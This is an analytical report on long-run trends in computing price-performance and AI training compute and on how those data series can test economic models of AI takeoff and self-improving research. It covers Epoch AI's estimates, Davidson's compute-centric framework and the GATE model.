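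Estimates from real chips can differ even more. Bergal (2019) found that GPU speed per dollar doubled every 4.4 years at 32 bits, every 3.0 years at 16 bits, and every 1.8 years in a 16-bit mode that combines multiplication with addition. Over a decade, the slowest of these rates gives a fivefold gain and the fastest a 47-fold gain. Epoch AI found almost the same rate at 16 bits as at 32, and its researchers distrust the 1.8-year figure because it is based on nine data points.

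Gains from lower precision are also nearly used up. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which together make hardware about eight times faster, equivalent to 23 percent a year over a decade. Epoch AI sees little or no room for further reductions, so growth in the fastest-format measure will slow unless other improvements speed up enough to compensate.

Measures of speed per dollar also depend on which prices they use. Our World in Data's *GPU computational performance per dollar* (2025) uses launch prices. Epoch AI estimates what buyers paid, which for an H100 fell from $30,000 in 2023 to $26,000 in 2025. That drop raised speed per dollar by 15 percent, a gain that a launch-price series misses. Prices paid are not fully comparable either, because Google and Amazon design their own chips and pay manufacturing partners for them. Their costs exclude the large margin that Nvidia charges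 its customers, so their chips look like better value than they would be to an outside buyer.

Adjusting for inflation makes little difference to recent growth, which was 49 percent a year in constant dollars and 45 percent in nominal dollars. The adjustment could matter a great deal before the Second World War, when Nordhaus's measure grew by only about 2 percent a year and an error in the price index could be as large as the growth.

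Finally, Top500 speeds are measured on an actual calculation, but chip speeds are usually theoretical peaks taken from specification sheets. A chip often runs far below its peak because data arrives too slowly from memory or other chips. Growth in peak speed can also understate growth in useful capacity. In November 2026, Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reported that the world's capacity for running AI agents had grown 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit computing capacity had grown 2.6-fold.

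### Testing for superexponential growth

Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2011), in *Superexponential Long-term Trends in Information Technology*, re-examined Koh and Magee's six series. Koh and Magee had fitted straight lines to the logarithms, which assumes constant growth and independent errors. Nagy and colleagues found that neither assumption held. Like Koh and Magee, they used only the observations that set a new record, so they did not need data on every ordinary machine. They then fitted the curve

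y(t) = (1 + λ(α + β·t))^(1/λ)

where α and β set the level and pace of growth and λ sets its shape. This is the solution of the growth equation with λ = −B, so a negative λ means superexponential growth. Nagy and colleagues also let errors at nearby dates resemble each other.

In all six series, λ was statistically significantly below zero. On such a curve, the doubling time falls by 0.693·B years every year. With B = 0.1, for example, it would fall from eight years to one in about a century, while the quantity grew a billionfold. B has to be small for computing, because at 0.55, Roodman's value for world output, a trillionfold increase in size would raise the growth rate four-millionfold. The margins of error were too wide for Nagy and colleagues to date the singularities usefully.

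They suggest one way such a curve could arise. An innovation needs many components and cannot appear until the last of them is ready. The date of the last of many independent events usually follows one of three types of probability distribution. If cost depends in a particular way on the probability that the innovation has arrived by a given date, one type produces exponential growth and another slower growth. The third has a latest possible date and produces hyperbola-like growth that becomes infinite on that date. These results depend heavily on the assumption about cost, which they did not test separately.

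Nagy and colleagues also tried an exponential with a single break, at a date estimated from the data, and a double exponential, proposed by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. In a double exponential, the growth rate grows exponentially but the quantity never reaches infinity. Judged by the Bayesian information criterion, the exponential with a break fit better than the original curve in five of the six series, and the double exponential fit worse in four, but the differences were too small to rank the three curves. They could reject only a constant growth rate, so their result fits a single jump in the growth rate about as well as it fits smooth acceleration.

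The curve with a break would probably not predict well, because a trend that has changed once could change again, and the model doesn't indicate when. This is a fair objection to using the curve for forecasts, but it is not evidence that past growth was smooth.

*Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), a later study by Nagy, Farmer and two colleagues, compared two older rules. Under Moore's law, in the form they used, costs fall exponentially over time. Under Wright's law, costs fall by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The two rules predicted costs almost equally well because production had also grown exponentially. Data of this kind therefore can't show whether building chips faster would make them improve faster.

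### Early machines and recent growth

Much of the acceleration in calculation depends on the oldest machines. Nordhaus's rough figures imply continuously compounded growth of 2.3 percent a year before the Second World War and at least 42 percent after it, while performance at the start of the second period was only about ten times that at the start of the first. Together, these figures give B = ln(42/2.3)/ln(10), or about 1.26. A curve with that exponent, growing at 42 percent, would reach infinity in under two years. Computing kept growing for decades at rates of the same order, so one exponent cannot describe both periods. A smooth curve fitted to both is a compromise that depends on how many early machines are in the data.

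The measured growth rate also depends on where the record is split. With a split in 1900, growth in the later period averages 30 to 35 percent a year, and that period still includes a sharp acceleration. With a split around 1940, the later average is over 50 percent a year, and most of the acceleration happens at the split.

Progress in storage and data transmission also sped up. This is better evidence for Nagy and colleagues' view, because the switch from clerks to electronic computers cannot directly explain it. But both fields had abrupt changes of their own, such as the moves from punch cards to magnetic tape and from coaxial to optical cable.

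The price-performance of computing hardware has shown little sign of lasting acceleration since the 1940s. FLOP per dollar has doubled every 2.3 years for general-purpose processors since 1940, and it doubled every 2.5 years for GPUs between 2006 and 2021. Epoch AI also lists a 2001 estimate by Nordhaus that instructions per dollar doubled every 1.6 years, and the GPU trend looks like a slowdown compared with that figure.

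The 1.7-year doubling time for 2023 to 2025 appears to show faster improvement than before, and its 90 percent interval, 1.4 to 2.3 years, excludes the older GPU figure. But Epoch AI found that speed per dollar grew by only 6 percent a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Blackwell, Nvidia's successor to the H100 generation. A curve fitted to those three years alone would show sharp acceleration, though they contain only one major change of product. Measured across successive generations of chips, performance per dollar has doubled about every 2.5 years since the early 2010s, and Epoch AI finds that Blackwell continues this pattern.

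## How fast has AI training compute grown?

Training compute has grown far faster than world output or the speed of computer chips. Epoch AI estimates that the compute used to train notable models has grown 4.4-fold a year since 2010, doubling every five to six months. But many of the figures behind this rate are themselves estimates, and the largest developers now disclose less of the information that researchers need to make them.

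### The database

The main source is Epoch AI's database of AI models, which covers 1950 to the present. In November 2026, it listed 3,731 models and included training compute figures for 1,429 of them (38 percent).

Epoch AI marked 1,128 models as notable, using rules set out in *Inclusion*, a page of its documentation. A model qualifies if it has over 5,000 citations, over a million monthly users, the best performance to date on a recognised benchmark, or comparable historical importance. It also qualifies if its training cost more than $1 million or 1 percent of the cost of the most expensive model so far, whichever is greater. Staff can add other models at their discretion.

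The database also labels 138 models "frontier" because they were among the five largest by training compute when they were released. Its front page still defines the frontier as the top ten and sets the citation threshold for "notable" models at only 1,000, so results for either group depend on which definition the researchers used.

Only 215 of the models date from before 2010, compared with 3,306 since. The older ones come mainly from textbooks and reviews, which tend to favour successes. Among recent models, the inclusion rules probably favour big ones, because an expensive model qualifies on release while a cheap academic one needs years to collect 5,000 citations. That would make the fitted growth rate somewhat too high, though nobody has measured by how much.

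### Counting operations and counting chips

Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning models* defines training compute as the FLOP needed to train the final version of a system. If the developer has not published that total, there are two main ways to estimate it.

One is to count the operations. A neural network contains a large number of adjustable values called parameters. To process one token, which is a word or part of a word, it performs about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition. During training, the computer then works backwards through the network to find out how to adjust each parameter, which takes about twice as many operations again. That makes six in total:

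training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in 2020, has 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. Its estimated training compute is 6 × 175 billion × 300 billion, or about 3 × 10^23 FLOP. Some newer models use only a fraction of their parameters for each token, so the estimate for them includes only those parameters.

The other method starts from the hardware:

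training compute ≈ chips × peak speed × time × share of peak speed achieved

Epoch AI's *Estimation* applies this to ImageGPT, an OpenAI image model from 2020. OpenAI disclosed that training took roughly 2,500 V100-days, equivalent to 250 Nvidia V100 chips running for ten days. A V100 can perform 125 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. If the chips achieved 30 percent of that, the total is 2,500 × 86,400 seconds × 125 trillion × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP. Large training runs typically achieve 30 to 50 percent, and at 50 percent the estimate would be 1.35 × 10^22 FLOP.

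Meta published enough about Llama 2-70B, a language model from 2023, for Epoch AI to estimate its training compute with both methods. The hardware records give 7.7 × 10^23 FLOP if the chips achieved 40 percent of their peak speed, and counting operations gives 8.4 × 10^23, or 9 percent more. This close agreement depends on the 40 percent assumption, since at 30 percent the hardware estimate would have been 5.8 × 10^23.

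Neither method adjusts for precision, so the move to numbers with fewer bits has raised measured training compute.

When a developer discloses almost nothing about a model, Epoch AI can estimate its training compute from its benchmark scores. Its researchers take models whose training compute they know, fit a curve of score against compute for each benchmark, and read off how much compute the new model's scores would normally require. This approach cannot separate the effect of better methods from that of more compute, so if a developer gets the same scores from half the FLOP, the estimate will be twice the true figure. The researchers try to limit the problem by comparing models of similar efficiency.

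### How large the errors are

Epoch AI grades its records by their 90 percent range. A "Confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "Likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "Speculative" one within a factor of 31. A missing detail about number formats can be enough to make a figure "Likely" rather than "Confident". For MedBERT, a small medical model, that detail could change the result fourfold.

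The central estimate for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, is 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP. It has the label "Speculative" because it relies on second-hand reports about the hardware and training time. Taken literally, the range runs from 7 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice GPT-3's training compute, to 6.5 × 10^26 FLOP, more than any figure in the table behind Epoch AI's trend.

Errors like these affect an estimated growth rate less than the estimate for a single model. If they are independent, they mostly cancel across hundreds of models, and even a threefold error is small compared with a billionfold rise. Errors shared by the newest figures are more serious. If researchers measured fivefold annual growth over five years, but all the figures at the end were three times too high, true growth would have been fourfold a year.

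### What the figure leaves out

Before the final run, developers test ideas in smaller experiments, generate data and train models they never release. Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, compared the cost of final runs with three companies' total spending on compute for research and development. Final runs made up 9.6 percent of the total at OpenAI in 2024. The shares were 12.3 percent at Z.ai and 22.6 percent at MiniMax, two Chinese companies that disclosed their spending when they listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange.

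The MiniMax share is especially uncertain, because about 40 percent of its estimated training cost comes from one model that could have cost from $5 million to $51 million. All three figures are shares of cost. Final runs probably make up a larger share of FLOP, because experiments waste more chip time than final runs do on failed jobs and waiting.

If final training runs always took a tenth of research compute, leaving out the rest would not affect the measured growth rate. But if their share halved over two years while the compute they used grew 4-fold a year, total research compute would grow 5.7-fold a year.

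The compute used for reinforcement learning is harder to estimate. A language model learns to predict text in pre-training, and developers refine how it behaves in post-training. They used to spend about 100 times as much compute on pre-training as on post-training. Since late 2024, they have put much more into reinforcement learning, a part of post-training in which a model attempts many problems and training strengthens whatever led to good answers. The factor of six fits reinforcement learning poorly, because writing an answer takes only about two operations per parameter for each token, and a model may write many answers for each one it learns from. To estimate the compute, an outsider would need to know how many answers the model wrote.

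Estimates can differ greatly depending on how they treat such work. OpenAI's 2018 analysis *AI and Compute* found that AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program that learned the board game Go by playing against itself, had used 300,000 times as much compute as AlexNet, an influential image classifier from 2012. Epoch AI's table lists 4.7 × 10^17 FLOP for AlexNet, which would put AlphaGo Zero at 1.4 × 10^23. But the table lists only 6.5 × 10^20 for AlphaGo Zero, about 200 times less. Epoch's newer figure probably leaves out the games the program played against itself, which accounted for most of its compute.

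If a developer trains a small model on synthetic text from a large one, the large model's training compute could also count towards the small model's total. Epoch AI includes the compute of a pre-trained model that a developer builds on directly, but it is less clear whether to include one that only supplied data.

Training compute also excludes the compute used to run a model for its users. A reasoning model can often produce a better answer if it runs for longer, so developers can improve results by using more compute after training has ended.

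### Falling disclosure

The AI Index, an annual report from a Stanford University institute, found that industry produced over 90 percent of notable models in 2025 (Stanford HAI, 2026). It also found that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose parameter counts, dataset sizes or training times for several of their most resource-intensive systems. Both estimation methods require these figures.

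*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* scores developers out of 100 for openness. The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, and training compute was among the subjects companies disclosed least about. Part of the fall may be because the index added new questions and three more companies, Alibaba, DeepSeek and xAI.

Stanford HAI notes that training compute has kept rising and that researchers can still estimate it independently. But for the least documented models, they have to rely on leaks, benchmark scores or partial information about hardware.

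The table behind Epoch AI's trend for notable models ends in September 2025. It has figures for five of these eight leading American models announced earlier that year:

| Model | Developer | Announced in 2025 | Training compute (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 3 | xAI | February | 3.5 × 10^26 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Anthropic | February | 3.3 × 10^25 |
| GPT-4.5 | OpenAI | February | 2.1 × 10^26 |
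| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Google | March | None |
| Llama 4 Behemoth | Meta | April | 5.2 × 10^25 |
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | May | None |
| Grok 4 | xAI | July | 5.0 × 10^26 |
| GPT-5 | OpenAI | August | None |

The table does not show which of the five figures the developers reported and which are estimates.

In September 2026, Epoch AI still named Grok 4's training run as the largest known. If the record had grown fivefold a year, it would have passed 3 × 10^27 FLOP by then. Perhaps nobody had trained a model with that much compute, or someone had and kept the figure secret.

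### Why the fitted trends differ

OpenAI's 2018 analysis found that the compute used in the largest training runs had doubled every 3.4 months since 2012, a growth rate of more than elevenfold a year. AlphaGo Zero was the largest system in the analysis, so the result depended heavily on counting the compute used for self-play.

Jaime Sevilla and colleagues first built the database for their 2022 study, *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning*, which found that training compute had doubled about every 20 months before 2010 and about every six months after that. Epoch AI repeated the analysis in 2024 with more than three times as many estimates for the years since 2010. The table gives these results and more recent ones. The intervals are 90 percent ranges, except those from the 2022 study, which are 95 percent ranges.

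| Models | Period | Growth per year | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notable, 2022 study | 2010–2022 | 4.4-fold | 3.8–5.3 |
| Large-scale, 2022 study | 2016–2022 | 2.3-fold | 1.6–3.0 |
| Notable | 2010–June 2020 | 3.2-fold | 2.7–3.8 |
| Notable | 2010–May 2024 | 4.1-fold | 3.7–4.6 |
| Notable | 2010–September 2025 | 4.7-fold | 4.3–5.2 |
| Frontier (top ten) | 2010–June 2020 | 6.9-fold | 5.9–8.0 |
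| Frontier (top ten) | 2010–May 2024 | 5.3-fold | 4.9–5.7 |
| Frontier, without two AlphaGo systems | 2018–May 2024 | 4.2-fold | 3.6–4.9 |
| Frontier, with them | 2018–May 2024 | 3.3-fold | 2.8–4.1 |
| Notable language models | June 2017–May 2024 | 9.5-fold | 7.4–12.2 |
| Top ten language models | Mid-2020–May 2024 | 5.0-fold | 3.1–7.3 |
| Frontier language models | Since 2020 | 5-fold | 4–6 |

The 4.7-fold figure comes from the same page as the headline rate of 4.4-fold, and the page does not explain the difference. Over ten years, the higher rate would produce almost twice as much growth. Even the fit to 428 models explains only 60 percent of the variation in the logarithm of training compute, because notable models from the same year can differ so much. Those from 2023 range from 4.9 × 10^16 FLOP for a small biology model to 5.0 × 10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra, a billionfold difference.

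The training compute of language models grew fast mostly because they started far below the largest systems in other fields, such as game-playing programs. They caught up with them around the time of GPT-3, and growth among the top ten language models then slowed to about fivefold a year.

The definition of the frontier also has a large effect on the estimated growth rate. The 2022 study counted a model as large-scale if it was well above average for its time. Applying that rule to the 2024 data gives growth of 3.7-fold a year instead of 5.3-fold. The number of top models counted matters much less, since any number from 5 to 20 gives growth of between 5.15-fold and 5.44-fold a year.

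Including the two AlphaGo systems raises the estimated growth rate before 2018 and lowers it afterwards, because they fall near the middle of the record and used unusually large amounts of compute for their time. Leaving them out is reasonable, since most of that compute went into simulated games. But reinforcement learning now takes up a growing share of language model training too, so excluding self-play from old systems while counting similar work in new ones would be inconsistent.

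The most useful results for studying acceleration come from Epoch AI's comparison of four curves: a plain exponential, an exponential with a change of slope, an exponential with a sudden jump, and a hyperbola. For frontier models, the hyperbola did much worse than the plain exponential, with a Bayesian information criterion score 37 points higher. The exponential with a change of slope did 38 points better than the plain exponential, and the change was a slowdown around 2018. Between 2010 and 2024, frontier training compute therefore grew more slowly as it got larger, which implies a negative scale exponent B over that period.

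The results are less clear for notable models as a whole. The hyperbola scored less than 3 points worse than the exponential, too small a gap to rule out acceleration. When the researchers refitted the curves to random resamples of the data, they chose a curve with a change of slope in 42 percent of cases. The 90 percent interval for the growth rate after that change ran from 3.9-fold to about 107,000-fold a year. It was this wide because in some resamples the change came in late 2023, leaving only a few months of data after it.

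Training compute grew much more slowly before 2010, so acceleration is easiest to see in data that include those earlier years. But the older data are sparse, and growth sped up when developers started investing heavily in deep learning. A single jump in the growth rate fits that record at least as well as a smooth curve. Epoch AI suggests that researchers in the early 2010s had access to far more computing power than they used, so they could scale up quickly until they needed dedicated clusters, at around 10^22 FLOP. This would explain why growth was fast at first and slowed later, but Epoch AI's researchers are not confident in it.

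The 2024 analysis also included a check of whether growth of four- to fivefold a year would have predicted the training compute of later models. Starting from GPT-3 in May 2020, that rate gives 1 to 3 × 10^25 FLOP by GPT-4's release, and GPT-4's estimated compute is 2 × 10^25. For Gemini Ultra, it gives 4 to 8 × 10^25, and the estimate is 5 × 10^25. Grok 4 is a stricter test because it came out after the analysis. Its estimated compute implies growth of 4.2-fold a year since GPT-3, which is also within the four- to fivefold range.

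### The case of GPT-5

Before GPT-5, OpenAI used roughly 100 times as much training compute for each new generation of GPT as for the previous one. GPT-5 would have needed 10^27 FLOP to continue the pattern, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* Instead, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025), it probably used less than GPT-4.5, which OpenAI had released less than six months earlier.

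This was because new post-training techniques made pre-training on that scale unnecessary. As a rough illustration, a developer who would have spent $200 million on pre-training and $2 million on post-training could use the new techniques to get the same performance with $20 million of pre-training and the same spending on post-training. Applying the techniques to GPT-4.5 might have produced an even better model. But experiments on a larger model take more time and compute, and OpenAI was under pressure to release something soon because Anthropic's models were better at coding.

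This account is plausible, but Epoch AI has no exact figures for either model. The trend depends heavily on what researchers track. Training compute for the most compute-intensive models kept growing about fivefold a year, but most of the best-performing models released in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its training compute, which is growth of at most 1.6-fold a year. OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025, so GPT-5's smaller final training run does not mean that developing it took less compute overall.

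Epoch AI expected the slowdown to be temporary. Post-training compute could grow quickly at first because it started small. By one estimate, developers could scale it up tenfold every four months, which would take it from 1 percent of pre-training compute to matching it in eight months. After that, further growth would require more total compute. Epoch AI therefore predicted that GPT-6 would probably use more training compute than GPT-4.5. OpenAI announced GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, when Grok 4 was still the largest known training run, so GPT-6's training compute was either no more than Grok 4's or not publicly known.

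### More chips, longer runs and better chips

Epoch AI divides the growth of frontier training compute since 2018 into three parts. The number of chips in a training run grew 1.69-fold a year, training time 1.53-fold, and the speed of each chip 1.41-fold. On a logarithmic scale, more chips account for 41 percent of the growth, longer runs for 33 percent and faster chips for 27 percent. Multiplying the rates gives 3.6-fold a year, less than the 4.2-fold measured directly, because developers disclosed different details for different models.

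The split is fairly stable but depends somewhat on the data used. If the data start in 2017, chip speed grows 1.6-fold a year instead of 1.41-fold. Among the top five models, the share from more chips rises to 48 percent. Better use of the chips may have added about 10 percent a year, though only 22 models have the data needed to estimate this.

Training runs cannot keep getting longer at this rate. If runs that take three months became 1.53 times longer each year, they would take more than two years five years later. Long before then, developers would do better to wait and start with better chips and algorithms. Epoch AI suggests that an end to longer runs could slow the growth of training compute after 2027. If runs stopped getting longer, growth would fall from 4.2-fold to 2.7-fold a year, unless developers added chips faster.

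Training runs have become more expensive as they use more chips. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier, Rahman and colleagues, 2024) found that the cost of the most compute-intensive runs had grown 2.4-fold a year since 2016 (95 percent range 2.0 to 3.1). Epoch AI puts the cost of training Grok 4 at around $500 million. If costs kept growing 2.4-fold a year from there, a single run would cost $100 billion by about 2031 and $3 trillion by 2035.

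Training compute might not keep growing fivefold a year, because over ten years that would amount to an increase of almost ten millionfold. If computing speed per dollar kept improving by 49 percent a year, as it has recently, it would rise about 54-fold, and spending would have to rise about 180,000-fold to cover the rest. If the first training run cost $500 million, the last would cost about $90 trillion, which is comparable to the world's annual output.

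Spending on compute can grow much faster than the economy only while it is a small share of the economy. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute for all purposes in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. Five more years of tripling would bring its annual spending to about $12 trillion. Training compute therefore cannot keep growing at its post-2010 rate for decades unless AI also makes the economy grow much faster.

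### Effective compute

Developers also learn to get more from each FLOP. Effective compute accounts for this by multiplying training compute by the gain in algorithmic efficiency since a base year. If a developer trains a model with 10^25 FLOP and methods ten times as efficient as those of 2020, the model has 10^26 FLOP of effective compute in 2020 terms. On this measure, GPT-5 could be an advance on GPT-4.5 even with a smaller training run. For example, if it used half the training compute and methods ten times as efficient, it would have five times the effective compute.

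Researchers usually measure algorithmic progress by how fast it reduces the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance. In 2020, Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown of OpenAI found that matching AlexNet's accuracy took 44 times less compute in 2019 than in 2012, a halving every 16 months. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), by Anson Ho and colleagues, estimated that the compute language models needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved every eight months between 2012 and 2023, with a 95 percent range of 5 to 14 months.

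Any estimate of effective compute depends heavily on which part of that range is used. If training compute grows fivefold a year, effective compute grows 9-fold a year at the slow end and 26-fold at the fast end. Over five years, better algorithms alone multiply effective compute by about 20 at the slow end and 4,100 at the fast end.

Part of the difficulty is that the gain depends on the task. The tenfold saving from reasoning techniques is rough and varies between benchmarks, and a method that greatly improves mathematics may do little for writing. According to Epoch AI, the cost of running a language model at a fixed level of performance has fallen 9-fold to 900-fold a year, depending on the level. That fall also reflects cheaper hardware and lower profit margins, so it does not measure algorithmic progress alone.

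Falling disclosure makes the problem worse because it leads researchers to infer a model's training compute from its benchmark scores, and these estimates may already include some of the benefit of better algorithms. Multiplying them by a further allowance for algorithmic progress would count that benefit twice. One way to avoid this is to train models with old and new methods on the same amount of compute and compare them. In an article listed in Epoch AI's *AI software progress*, Ho and Parker Whitfill argue for more experiments, saying that the debate about a software-driven intelligence explosion relies on shakier data than most people realise.

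## How can these series test a model of AI takeoff?

A takeoff model combines numbers that researchers have measured with numbers they have had to guess. If its forecast depends mainly on the guesses, the model can fit history well and still predict the speed of takeoff poorly. The first step in testing a model is therefore to find out where its inputs come from.

### From the FLOP gap to takeoff speed

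Davidson (2023), in *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, asks how long it would take to get from AI that could readily automate 20 percent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020, to AI that could automate all of them. His model tracks the effective compute of the largest training run:

effective compute = software efficiency × FLOP per dollar × dollars spent

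Because the three quantities multiply, their logarithmic growth rates add up. Researchers have historical data on all three, but none on the distance to cover, which Davidson calls the effective FLOP gap. This is how many times more effective compute it takes to train AI that can do every cognitive task than AI that can do a fifth of them. His best guess is four orders of magnitude (a factor of 10,000), but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. In a shorter account, *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff*, he says he interpolated the requirements for every level of automation between 20 and 100 percent.

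In the simplest calculation, effective compute first grows by 0.7 orders of magnitude a year. Growth slows to 0.4 once developers can no longer increase the share of the world's chips used for a single training run. The average is about 0.5, so crossing four orders of magnitude takes eight years. Modelling investment in more detail, including its bottlenecks, lengthens this to about 12 years. Letting AI speed up research and the economy then shortens it to about five.

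Davidson also ran the model many times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. The median fell to about four years, because the gap cannot be wide if full automation needs little compute. It fell to about three once he allowed for AI research being easier to automate than other work. The 10th percentile was 0.8 years and the 90th was 12.5. He then used his own judgment to adjust for things the model leaves out, such as delays in deploying AI, which kept the median at three years but raised the 90th percentile to 20.

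According to Epoch AI, training compute for frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020. If algorithmic efficiency grew threefold a year, effective compute grew 15-fold a year, or about 1.2 orders of magnitude. The table shows how long it would take to cross gaps of different sizes at that rate and at Davidson's average, without any help from AI.

| Effective FLOP gap | Years at 0.5 orders of magnitude a year | Years at 1.2 orders of magnitude a year |
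|---|---|---|
| 10-fold | 2 | 0.9 |
| 10,000-fold | 8 | 3.4 |
| 100-million-fold | 16 | 6.8 |

The choice of speed changes the answer by a factor of a little over two, and the choice of gap by a factor of eight. Davidson has good reason to expect a slower rate than the recent one, because spending on a single run cannot keep outgrowing the supply of chips. More data on training compute would help with the speed, but even a perfect record of past training runs would not show how much compute full automation requires.

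### The inputs to GATE

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) describes a model that links AI development to the whole economy. A simulated planner divides the world's output between consumption, ordinary capital, computing hardware and research to maximize long-run consumption. As effective compute grows, it automates more tasks, which raises output and pays for more compute. Epoch AI gives a default and a source for each input, so readers can fairly easily separate data from judgement.

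| Input | Default | Range | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|
| World output at the start | $110 trillion | $105–115 trillion | World Bank figures, extended at 3 percent a year |
| Return to hardware research | 5.2 | 4.3–7.1 | GPU data, 2006–2022 |
| Return to software research | 1.25 | Roughly tenfold uncertainty in one component | Studies of computer chess, computer vision and other fields |
| Largest training run | 5 × 10^25 FLOP | 2 × 10^25 to 2 × 10^26 | Estimate for Gemini Ultra |
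| Spending on hardware research | $100 billion a year | $10 billion to $1 trillion | Five companies' spending and an assumed pattern for 100 firms |
| Training compute for full automation | 10^36.5 FLOP | 10^33 to 10^41 | Judgement, from comparisons with brains and evolution |
| FLOP gap, as a share of the distance to full automation | 0.55 | 0.4–0.8 | Judgement, from weak evidence |
| Largest possible gain in software efficiency | 10,000-fold | 50-fold to 100-million-fold | Judgement |

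Some of the inputs based on data also involve a good deal of judgement. To estimate spending on hardware research, Epoch AI took Intel's $17.5 billion and assumed that the second-largest firm spends half as much, the third a third as much, and so on down to the hundredth. That adds up to about $90 billion, which it rounded to $100 billion.

The FLOP gap is wider than Davidson's. The largest training run is 10.8 orders of magnitude short of full automation, and the gap is 55 percent of that distance, or 5.9 orders of magnitude (nearly 900,000-fold). At half an order of magnitude a year, crossing it would take 12 years instead of eight. Epoch AI's explanation of the inputs gives the share as 52 percent instead of 55, and the ceiling on software as 100,000-fold instead of 10,000-fold. The difference in the share matters little, because it narrows the gap only to 5.6 orders of magnitude, while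 the stated range for the share allows anything from 4.3 to 8.6.

### Returns to research

The return to research affects whether progress can feed itself, and historical series can at least help to estimate it. GATE uses a standard equation from growth economics:

growth rate of A = θ·R^λ·A^(−φ)

Here A is the level of a technology, such as the efficiency of AI software, R is research effort, and θ is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra effort speeds up progress. It is usually below 1, because researchers duplicate some of each other's work. The exponent φ measures how much harder further improvement becomes as the technology advances.

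When A and R both grow at steady rates, the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of R equals λ/φ. This ratio, the return to research (r), is the number of times the technology doubles when cumulative research effort doubles once. If r is 2, doubling cumulative effort makes the technology four times as good.

Suppose AI does all the research and research effort, R, grows in proportion to software efficiency, A. Replacing R with A in the equation makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−φ), so the scale exponent B is λ − φ, which is positive only when r is above 1.

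In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), Nicholas Bloom and three other economists measured research productivity by dividing growth by research effort. They found effort rising and productivity falling across a range of industries, products and firms, according to *From Grind to Grasp* (2026), which discusses when AI could keep improving itself. Falling productivity shows only that φ is positive, not that progress could never feed itself. If chips improve by 25 percent a year while research effort grows by 5 percent, for example, research productivity falls by almost 5 percent a year, but r is about 4.6.

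Epoch AI takes its estimate of r for software, 1.25, from *Estimating Idea Production* (2024), by Ege Erdil, Tamay Besiroglu and Anson Ho. The best data come from Stockfish, a chess program, for which λ is about 0.4. These values give a φ of 0.32 and a B of 0.08, so each doubling takes about 5 percent less time than the one before. At GATE's starting rate for software progress, 70 percent a year, the curve would reach infinity in about 18 years, but it would hit the default ceiling on software efficiency after about nine.

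That calculation assumes that research effort grows as fast as software efficiency. GATE instead measures effort in dollars, and Epoch AI assumes that doubling spending much less than doubles research labour. It therefore multiplies λ by 0.35, which lowers the return on software spending to 0.14/0.32, or about 0.44. This adjustment makes sense for human researchers, who are in limited supply. It is harder to justify once a laboratory can expand its research workforce by buying more chips, and without it the return goes back above the threshold.

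### Why the estimates vary so much

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, estimate the return from recent growth in algorithmic efficiency and research effort. They assume that both triple each year, which gives an r of exactly 1. But they also list other estimates of efficiency growth, and put the growth in AI laboratories' staff at two- to threefold a year. Combining those figures gives a wide range of returns:

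| Annual growth in algorithmic efficiency | Return if research effort doubles each year | Return if research effort triples each year |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (pre-training, small models) | 0.58 | 0.37 |
| 2.5-fold (pre-training, frontier models) | 1.32 | 0.83 |
| 3-fold (pre-training) | 1.58 | 1.00 |
| 10-fold (all methods) | 3.32 | 2.10 |

Four of these values are above 1, three are below it and one equals it. They differ partly because the tenfold estimate includes post-training and the others do not. Even for pre-training alone, the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold.

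If efficiency and research effort each grow at a constant rate, 15 years of data reveal little more than the ratio of the two rates, and more years of steady growth would add little. Anything else that improved steadily over the same period, such as the supply of data, could have caused part of the progress. To separate the effects, researchers would need periods when effort sped up or slowed down for reasons unrelated to the technology. They would also need to know how long research takes to improve efficiency, because this year's improvements may come from work done two years ago.

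Research effort is also hard to measure. Staff numbers include people who do no research, and Cunningham and colleagues found no data on how much laboratories spend running AI models to do research. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. If total research effort has started growing much faster, dividing one growth rate by the other no longer gives a reliable estimate of the return, because the formula assumes steady growth.

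### Is AI speeding up its own development?

Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one that could continue without any growth in outside inputs, such as human researchers or training compute. An acceleration can meet this definition even if AI does not do all the research, as long as each gain in efficiency contributes enough to the next one.

The calculation measures AI capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. A 1 percent gain in algorithmic efficiency adds about 0.065 points to a model's score. If each point raised research productivity by 15 percent, a 1 percent efficiency gain would raise productivity by about 1 percent. With a return to research of 1, the extra research would eventually produce another 1 percent gain in efficiency, and the cycle would repeat without fading. The threshold for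 self-sustaining gains is therefore about 15 percent per point.

They estimate the actual figure at about 9 percent. Anthropic's engineers reported that AI had made them four times as productive, and Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI's benefit to productivity was unclear. Spreading a fourfold gain evenly over 16 points gives about 9 percent per point. A 1 percent gain in efficiency would then lead to a further gain of about 0.56 percent, so the effect would fade.

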